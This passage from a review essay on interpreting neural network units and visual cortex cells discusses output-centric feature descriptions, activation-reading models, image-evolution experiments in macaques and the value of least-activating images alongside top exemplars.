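A high score therefore supports the claim that a feature responds to something recognizable, but it does not show that the model learned the feature in training, let alone that the model uses it. Le and colleagues included an untrained network in their 2011 face study, and its best unit barely beat guessing. This let them rule out the explanation that the responses to faces arose without training. Heap and colleagues could not rule out that explanation for their features, because a network with random weights can easily recognize a repeated word, while separating faces from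 other photographs is hard for it.

Given this finding, a researcher who cites such a score as evidence of what a model has learned should also report the score for an untrained copy. Features from trained models can still be meaningful, because two sets of features can earn the same average score even when one consists mostly of single words and the other includes abstract topics.

### What a unit does to the output

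All these scores concern what activates a unit, not how the unit affects later layers. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in 2023 with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. Lehky and Sejnowski had made the same objection about their curvature network in 1988.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, checked whether descriptions written from activating texts also predict what happens when someone strengthens a feature. Often they did not. The team proposed two ways of writing a description from the output side. One strengthens the feature while the model runs and records which tokens become more likely. The other needs no text at all. If v is the direction that the feature adds to the model's internal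 state, and u_j is the direction that the model associates with output token j, then

effect on token j ≈ v · u_j,

and the tokens with the highest values go to the describing model in place of exemplars. The approximation ignores everything that later layers do to v, so it works best for features near the output.

Output-side descriptions predicted a feature's effects better, and combining both kinds worked best overall. The output tokens also helped the team find texts that activate features previously thought to be dead. No text in the probe set had activated these features, so ranking could not produce exemplars for them.

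Work on weights continued with *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) and *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026). The latter still checks its descriptions against activations by having a language model write 40 texts that fit each description and 40 that do not. The prompt specifies literal examples for the first set and completely unrelated text for the second, which makes the test easy to pass. A neuron that responds to all animals would look like a perfect "dog" neuron if none of the unrelated texts mentioned another animal.

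Hoang and colleagues designed a stricter test of labels for units in image networks. For the label "golden retriever", they generate pictures of golden retrievers and of closely related things, such as other breeds of dog. The score is the share of pairs in which the golden retriever activates the unit more strongly. They compare closely related things because, with pictures of other animals, the wrong label "Pembroke corgi" could score almost as well as the right one.

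### Several descriptions for one unit

A single short description is also adequate only if the unit has a single meaning. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) allowed for several meanings in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. PRISM collects strongly activating texts, groups them by meaning, and has a language model describe each group separately. If the descriptions differ greatly, the unit is probably polysemantic. NeuronScope also separates a neuron's activations into groups, then repeatedly revises each description according to how well it predicts the activations.

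Hoang and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach to the same problem. They used GPT-4V to describe the images, but it tended to refuse when a unit's top images had no single theme. They therefore filtered the images first, keeping only those most similar to one another. This produces a usable label more often, but it discards the images that would have shown that the unit responds to more than one kind of image.

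Several descriptions can cover more of a unit's activations than one can, but they are also harder to prove wrong. Enough descriptions can fit any set of texts, much as the label of the Jennifer Aniston cell could be widened to "the two blond women from *Friends*". Each added description should therefore be tested on whether it predicts activations in new text. Grouping can only separate meanings that are present in the collected texts, so it misses meanings that activate the unit more weakly if the collection includes only texts with near-maximal activations.

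*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) suggests that weaker activations are worth describing. In the image networks it studied, a neuron's influence on the output was spread quite evenly over all inputs rather than concentrated in those with the highest activations. Its descriptions are weighted sums of concepts, such as a certain amount for "dog" plus a certain amount for "pet", which predict the neuron's activation for every image. The result weakens the common defence of exemplars that strong activations account for most of a neuron's influence, at least for neurons in image networks.

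### Descriptions without a list

Researchers have also trained language models to read activations directly, without ranked texts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that earlier versions, including one from 2024, handled narrow tasks such as answering questions about a model's system prompt. It presents more general models that take another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These questions usually concern that other model's whole state at one or more tokens, whereas an exemplar list concerns one unit across many texts.

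Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. One model turns a layer's list of activations, h, into a paragraph of text, z, and another tries to recover h from the text alone. Training minimizes

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the recovered list. For the models in the study, the text preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in h.

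Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. Neuronpedia now offers these autoencoders for open models alongside its feature pages.

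These texts also contain false statements. For example, the text generated for a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a statement repeated over neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a model can seem to read another model's thoughts when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations and inferred its answer from that text. An exemplar is easier to check, because anyone can run it through the network again and measure the activation.

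*SAEExplainer* (2026) and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) each train a model to describe individual sparse autoencoder features. *SAEVerbalizer* still uses exemplars to filter its reference descriptions. A language model compares the descriptions with activating texts and treats the point of maximum activation as the primary evidence.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write exemplars instead of descriptions. It receives a direction v and earns a reward for text x that brings the internal state of the studied model, h_t(x), as close as possible to that direction at some token t:

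s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x)).

Activation maximization for text can use a trained model to write inputs that activate a feature, instead of changing pixels step by step. Of 512 sparse autoencoder features, 89% responded to at least one of eight generated texts. For about 30%, the best of the eight activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

The generated texts made a known concept easier to identify than corpus passages did. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions from texts about 334 concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept from ten candidates. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time with eight generated texts and 61.4% of the time with the eight best passages from the corpus.

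The order reversed when a language model had to describe features and predict which new texts would activate them. The model identified 71% of the activating texts using descriptions written from the corpus passages, compared with 38% using descriptions written from the generated texts. The descriptions from generated texts led to fewer false predictions, so they were accurate but too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the generated texts, since the training reward favours only the closest match. Selecting a more varied set of generated texts did not close the gap.

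## Ranked images return to the visual cortex, 2019 to 2026

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write text that activates a feature, instead of searching a corpus for it. Neuroscientists had been doing something similar with images since 2019, using techniques borrowed largely from research on networks. Activation maximization requires the network's weights, which nobody has for a brain, so they could not apply it directly to a living cell and could only show images and count the cell's spikes.

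### Steering an image generator with a cell

Carlos Ponce and colleagues got around this in 2019 by using the responses of a macaque's cell to guide an image generator. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the method more systematically in *XDream*, short for "extending DeepDream with real-time evolution for activation maximization". DeepDream is a well-known program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects. Neuroscientists had earlier used a similar evolutionary process to breed shapes for cells.

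1. Start with 20 random codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers that the generator turns into an image.
2. Show the 20 images and record the response to each.
3. Recombine and slightly alter the codes that did best, to make 20 new ones.
4. Repeat for 500 generations, or 10,000 images in all.

Nobody knows the best possible stimulus for a living cell, so Xiao and Kreiman tested their search on network units, where they could compare the evolved images with a full ranking of 1.4 million photographs. For the goldfish output unit, the best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, the best of all 1.4 million gave 40.55, and the evolved image gave 72.42. The search also worked with noisy responses. When a good image produced only about five spikes, the evolved image still beat the best photograph for around half of the units in every layer tested except the deepest.

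They also blended pairs of evolved images that had started from different random codes. In the deeper layers, the halfway image activated the unit less than either original. The unit may therefore have several separate peaks, or one curved ridge that a straight line between two points misses. Xiao and Kreiman warn that even a varied set of optimal stimuli does not separate the features a cell responds to from the changes it tolerates.

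The generator limits what the search can find, but less severely than a probe set does. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) notes that this generator can produce contours, spots and textures that do not resemble any object.

### Ranking through a model of the cell

Closed-loop search spends the recording time on climbing towards one end of a cell's range. The alternative is to record responses to a few thousand images, train a network to predict them, and run the later experiments on the network. If r(x) is the number of spikes after image x and f(x) is the prediction, training typically minimizes

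Σ [ f(x) − r(x) log f(x) ],

which suits spike counts because it allows for more random variation at higher rates. The researchers then check the predictions on images they held back. A model that passes can rank any number of photographs, and it also has weights, so activation maximization works on it. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) uses the name "inception loops" for experiments that then show the computed images to the same cells.

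The model can be used for more than finding a maximum. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019) describes computing images that should make a cell fire at each of several chosen rates.

The model may be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on. Errors are most likely to matter at the top of a huge ranking, where a photograph can appear because the model scores it too high.

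### What it means to signal by firing less

A simple description of a cell's firing rate is

r(x) = max(0, b + d(x)),

where b is the rate at rest and d(x) is the effect of the image, which can be positive or negative. The table gives the rates, in spikes per second, of three invented cells.

| Image | Cell P | Cell Q | Cell R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave curves | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Grey screen | 2 | 30 | 30 |
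| Green dots | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Red stripes | 2 | 30 | 5 |

All three cells have the same top images, so anyone labelling them from exemplars would give them the same label. But Q fires less for green dots and R fires less for red stripes. A later cell that receives Q's output can tell green dots from a grey screen, because Q's response is 5 to the dots and 30 to the screen. A list of top images doesn't show this unless it extends to images that leave the cell below its resting rate.

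Green dots may inhibit P as strongly as they inhibit Q, but P fires so little at rest that its rate can barely fall. The drop is also hard to measure, because P produces an average of only 0.2 spikes in a tenth of a second at rest. If its spikes occur at random, an experimenter needs about 20 presentations of each image before the difference between 0.2 and 0 is twice its standard error. Three are enough for Q's drop from 30 to 5 spikes per second. Even so, Gross's group had found cells in 1972 whose firing only ever decreased.

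### The two ends of a ranking

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied both ends of the image ranking. They recorded from macaque V1 (the striate cortex) and V4, a later area whose cells respond to shape, texture and colour. They repeated the work in mouse V1 and two neighbouring areas, LM and LI.

| Animals and area | Cells recorded | Cells predicted well enough to use | Images ranked |
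|---|---|---|---|
| Two macaques, V1 | 453 | 443 | 1.2 million |
| Two macaques, V4 | 394 | 205 | 1.2 million |
| Eight mice, V1 | 598 | 561 | 200,000 |
| The same mice, LM | 350 | 325 | 200,000 |
| The same mice, LI | 126 | 113 | 200,000 |

The monkeys looked at a fixed point while 15 images appeared in a row, each for 120 milliseconds. This allowed up to 20,000 presentations a day, far too few to cover ImageNet, so the researchers ranked predictions instead. They gave all images the same overall contrast within the receptive field to keep dim or nearly blank photographs from filling the bottom of the list. They acknowledge that this does not equalize contrast perfectly for cells with nonlinear responses.

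They sorted the cells by the skewness of their predicted responses,

skewness = average of ((r − r̄)/σ)³,

where r̄ is a cell's mean response and σ its standard deviation. A symmetrical spread has a skewness of 0. A cell that barely responds to most images and strongly to a few has a high value. The cells formed a continuum with no natural break, and Karantzas and colleagues set a cutoff at 2, roughly the value for an exponential distribution. By that rule, 315 of the 443 V1 cells and 168 of the 205 V4 cells were "non-sparse". These cells tended to have higher resting rates, and their responses went both above and below rest.

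In non-sparse cells, the ten least activating images resembled one another about as much as the ten most activating images did. The researchers measured similarity using a network tuned to human judgements, and the images within each set were clearly more alike than random images. In V4, a cell might respond most to one arrangement of curves and colours and least to another. In V1, the least activating images differed from the most activating ones in orientation, fineness of pattern, texture or several of these at once. Simulations of Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells did not reproduce this. Shifting the preferred pattern sideways suppressed the simulated simple cells, while no particular pattern suppressed the complex ones.

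They then predicted each V4 cell's response to 200,000 images using only two numbers per image, its similarity to the cell's most activating images and its similarity to the least activating ones. This explained an average of 23% of the variation in non-sparse cells and 13% in sparse ones. When random images replaced both sets, the figures fell to 4% and 2%. Replacing only the least activating images hurt the prediction for non-sparse cells but hardly changed it for sparse ones. For non-sparse cells, then, the least activating images carry information that the most activating ones lack, though even with both sets, more than three-quarters of the variation remains unexplained.

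The rankings cover 1.2 million images, but the test images shown to the monkeys numbered only 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. Among these, the image with the lowest predicted response usually did leave a non-sparse cell firing below its resting rate. Predictions from a second, independently trained model also agreed about the extreme images. But the responses to the extreme images in the full ranking are still predictions, and Karantzas and colleagues name their reliance on models as the study's main limitation.

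### Showing the least activating images to the animal

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in *A Tale of Two Tails*. They recorded from V4 in two macaques with implanted 96-electrode arrays, fitted a compact network to each cell, and ran 500,000 photographs through it. They selected the ten or so photographs with the highest predicted responses, which they call preferred images, and as many with the lowest, which they call anti-preferred. In the next session they showed these to the monkey along with about 750 random photographs.

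For the median cell, the typical response to preferred images was higher than the responses to 98.5% of the random photographs, and the typical response to anti-preferred images was higher than only 5.5%. The models thus predicted both extremes, though the low end somewhat less well. The cells also responded less to anti-preferred images than to the blank grey screen that followed each image. Some of that difference could be a rebound after suppression, though in the example cell that Gondur and colleagues plot, firing also fell below its baseline. They had expected anti-preferred images to be mostly featureless, but the images were not.

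They then asked how much the anti-preferred images add to an account of the cell. For each of 219 cells, they trained new networks to imitate the cell's model, using different selections of images, and tested the networks on random photographs. With fewer than 5,000 training images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images beat a random selection. Preferred images alone and anti-preferred images alone both did worse than a random selection.

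A test with people comes closer to how researchers use exemplars. Participants first studied preferred images for a model of a V4 cell, anti-preferred images, both or neither. They then saw pairs of images and chose the one they thought would produce the larger response in the model, learning the right answer after each trial. Those who had studied both kinds of image did best. Those who had studied only preferred images did about as well as those who had studied none.

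This result is discouraging for lists of top images, although it covers only ten model cells, and the feedback gave everyone a chance to catch up. Participants also did the task for ten units of ResNet50, an image network, and for those units preferred images alone worked as well as both kinds together. Gondur and colleagues modelled the task on earlier experiments about explaining networks, so in this case the test for exemplars also came to neuroscience from AI.

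A reader also could not infer the anti-preferred feature from the preferred one. An idealized V1 cell that prefers vertical lines is suppressed most by horizontal ones. Gondur and colleagues looked for any such rule in V4 by checking whether cells with similar preferred images also had similar anti-preferred images. This happened hardly more often than after random shuffling. Karantzas and colleagues likewise saw no consistent opposition between preferred and anti-preferred images, but found that images at either extreme for one cell tended to be extreme for others, even in a different monkey.

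These findings restrict Barlow's claim that a high firing rate means certainty that the trigger feature is present, though it remains a fair description of the sparse cells. In a non-sparse cell, a moderate rate can mean that neither feature is present, and a low rate is evidence for a specific feature. Barlow's economical code, which keeps as few cells active as possible, also fits non-sparse cells less well because they fire at rest. Gondur and colleagues suggest that non-sparse coding increases capacity. When they cut off the lower half of the model cells' responses, they needed 2.5 times as many cells to recognize objects equally well.

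### Peaks and slopes

A ranking also leaves open whether its top images lie near the peak of a cell's response. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured the shape of the response around the images that closed-loop search had reached. After a search, they changed the image's code step by step in 10 to 20 independent directions and recorded the firing rate at each step. If z is the final code, v a direction and α the size of the step, then for small steps

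r(z + αv) ≈ r(z) + α (g · v) + ½ α² (vᵀHv),

where g is the slope of the response at z and H its curvature. At a peak the slope is zero and the curvature negative, so the tuning curve is bell-shaped. Away from a peak the slope dominates, and the curve looks like a ramp.

The recordings, from four macaques, fit this picture. The table covers the directions in which the image had a significant effect.

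| How well the search had worked | Directions | Bell-shaped | Ramp-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rose to a high level | 342 | 52% | 12% |
| Firing did not | 103 | 25% | 36% |

The same kind of cell can therefore seem to have an optimum or to respond more strongly the more a feature increases, depending on where the experimenter starts. The top-ranked photographs may well lie on the slope of the response curve, below its peak. The best goldfish photograph in Xiao and Kreiman's test reached only 56% of the activation of the evolved image. Karantzas and colleagues found roughly linear responses between a cell's two extremes, which is compatible with a bell-shaped curve close to the peak.

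In another part of the study, Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once, one with a generator that favours textures and one with a generator that favours whole objects. At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the first search produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird-like creature on grass, with about equal firing rates. Someone who saw only the second image would probably have concluded that the site responds to birds, but the two images together suggest that it responds to a curved edge like the one along the bird's neck.

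Wang and Ponce think most such pairs share a local feature, and that the cells are not responding to unrelated things. Their evidence supports this only weakly. They mapped which parts of each image best predicted the response. The maps for the two images from one site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for images from different sites.

### One index for brains and networks

Some cells do seem to respond to unrelated things, as polysemantic units do. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had tried to measure this in the same way for both. They trace the idea that single cells have meanings to Barlow, among others, and describe feature visualization as "the single-unit electrophysiology of artificial neural networks". Their index is the average similarity among the five images that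 most activate a unit:

index(u) = average of sim(x_j, x_k) over the top five images,

where sim comes from an image network adjusted to match human judgements. It agreed reasonably well with people's judgements for early layers of ResNet50 but less well for later ones.

They compared single units with directions that combine many units. To find the directions, they grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity across a whole layer and took the centre of each group. In ResNet50, the directions scored higher than the units. They then applied the method to published recordings from 449 sites in the macaque inferotemporal cortex and 159 cells in a face-selective part of it, and to brain scans of eight people. The directions scored higher in all three data sets. In the first, the top images for a direction showed, for example, faces, keyboard keys or round objects.

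Part of this advantage may come from the method itself, because similar images often produce similar patterns of activity. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about sentences in BERT. Klindt and colleagues also found the advantage in untrained networks, so it cannot by itself show what a system has learned. But they looked beyond the top five images, using a simulated version of a test for people. Given reference images, a program had to pick which of two images activated a unit or direction more. It still did better with directions than with units when all the images came from the middle of the activation range.

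### From cells back to units

The findings about suppression apply most directly to network units whose activation can be negative. For such a unit, zero plays the part of the resting rate. A later layer that multiplies a cell's rate by a weight w receives

w (b + d) = wb + wd,

and the constant wb only shifts the later unit's threshold. A cell with a high resting rate can thus transmit positive and negative values just as a signed unit does. The sentiment unit of 2017 was of this kind, as were the Llama neurons for which Choi and colleagues made two lists each.

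Many units in image networks pass through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so all the images below the cutoff tie for last place and picking ten as "least activating" would be arbitrary. Gondur and colleagues found that the difference from the brain grows with depth. The median skewness after the ReLU was 0.99 in an early layer of ResNet50 and 4.43 in a late one, compared with 0.87 for their V4 cells and 0.69 for cells from the inferotemporal cortex in another data set. A list of top images leaves out less about a late unit like this than about a typical V4 cell.

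A researcher can still read a unit's negative values before the ReLU sets them to zero, as in *Curve Detectors*. Those values help explain how the unit computes its output, but the next layer receives only zero. They also seem to be a poor match for what suppresses cells. Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of ResNet50 units. Their predictions were better with values from after the ReLU than from before it, and worst when they flipped the signs and kept only the values that had been negative.

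Sparse autoencoder features have no negative activations either. If a model represents two opposite properties at the two ends of one direction, the autoencoder needs a separate feature for each. Someone looking at one feature's exemplars would then have to find the other feature to learn that the two are opposites.

Low-ranked images can be useful even for a unit with a cutoff. Gondur and colleagues trained networks to imitate ResNet50 units from 2,000 images each. Training on preferred images alone worked better than training on a random selection, but adding anti-preferred images improved the imitation substantially. They explain that a network imitating a hypothetical dog detector from pictures of dogs alone may learn small differences between breeds, and has no examples showing that cats, aeroplanes and fruit leave the unit inactive.
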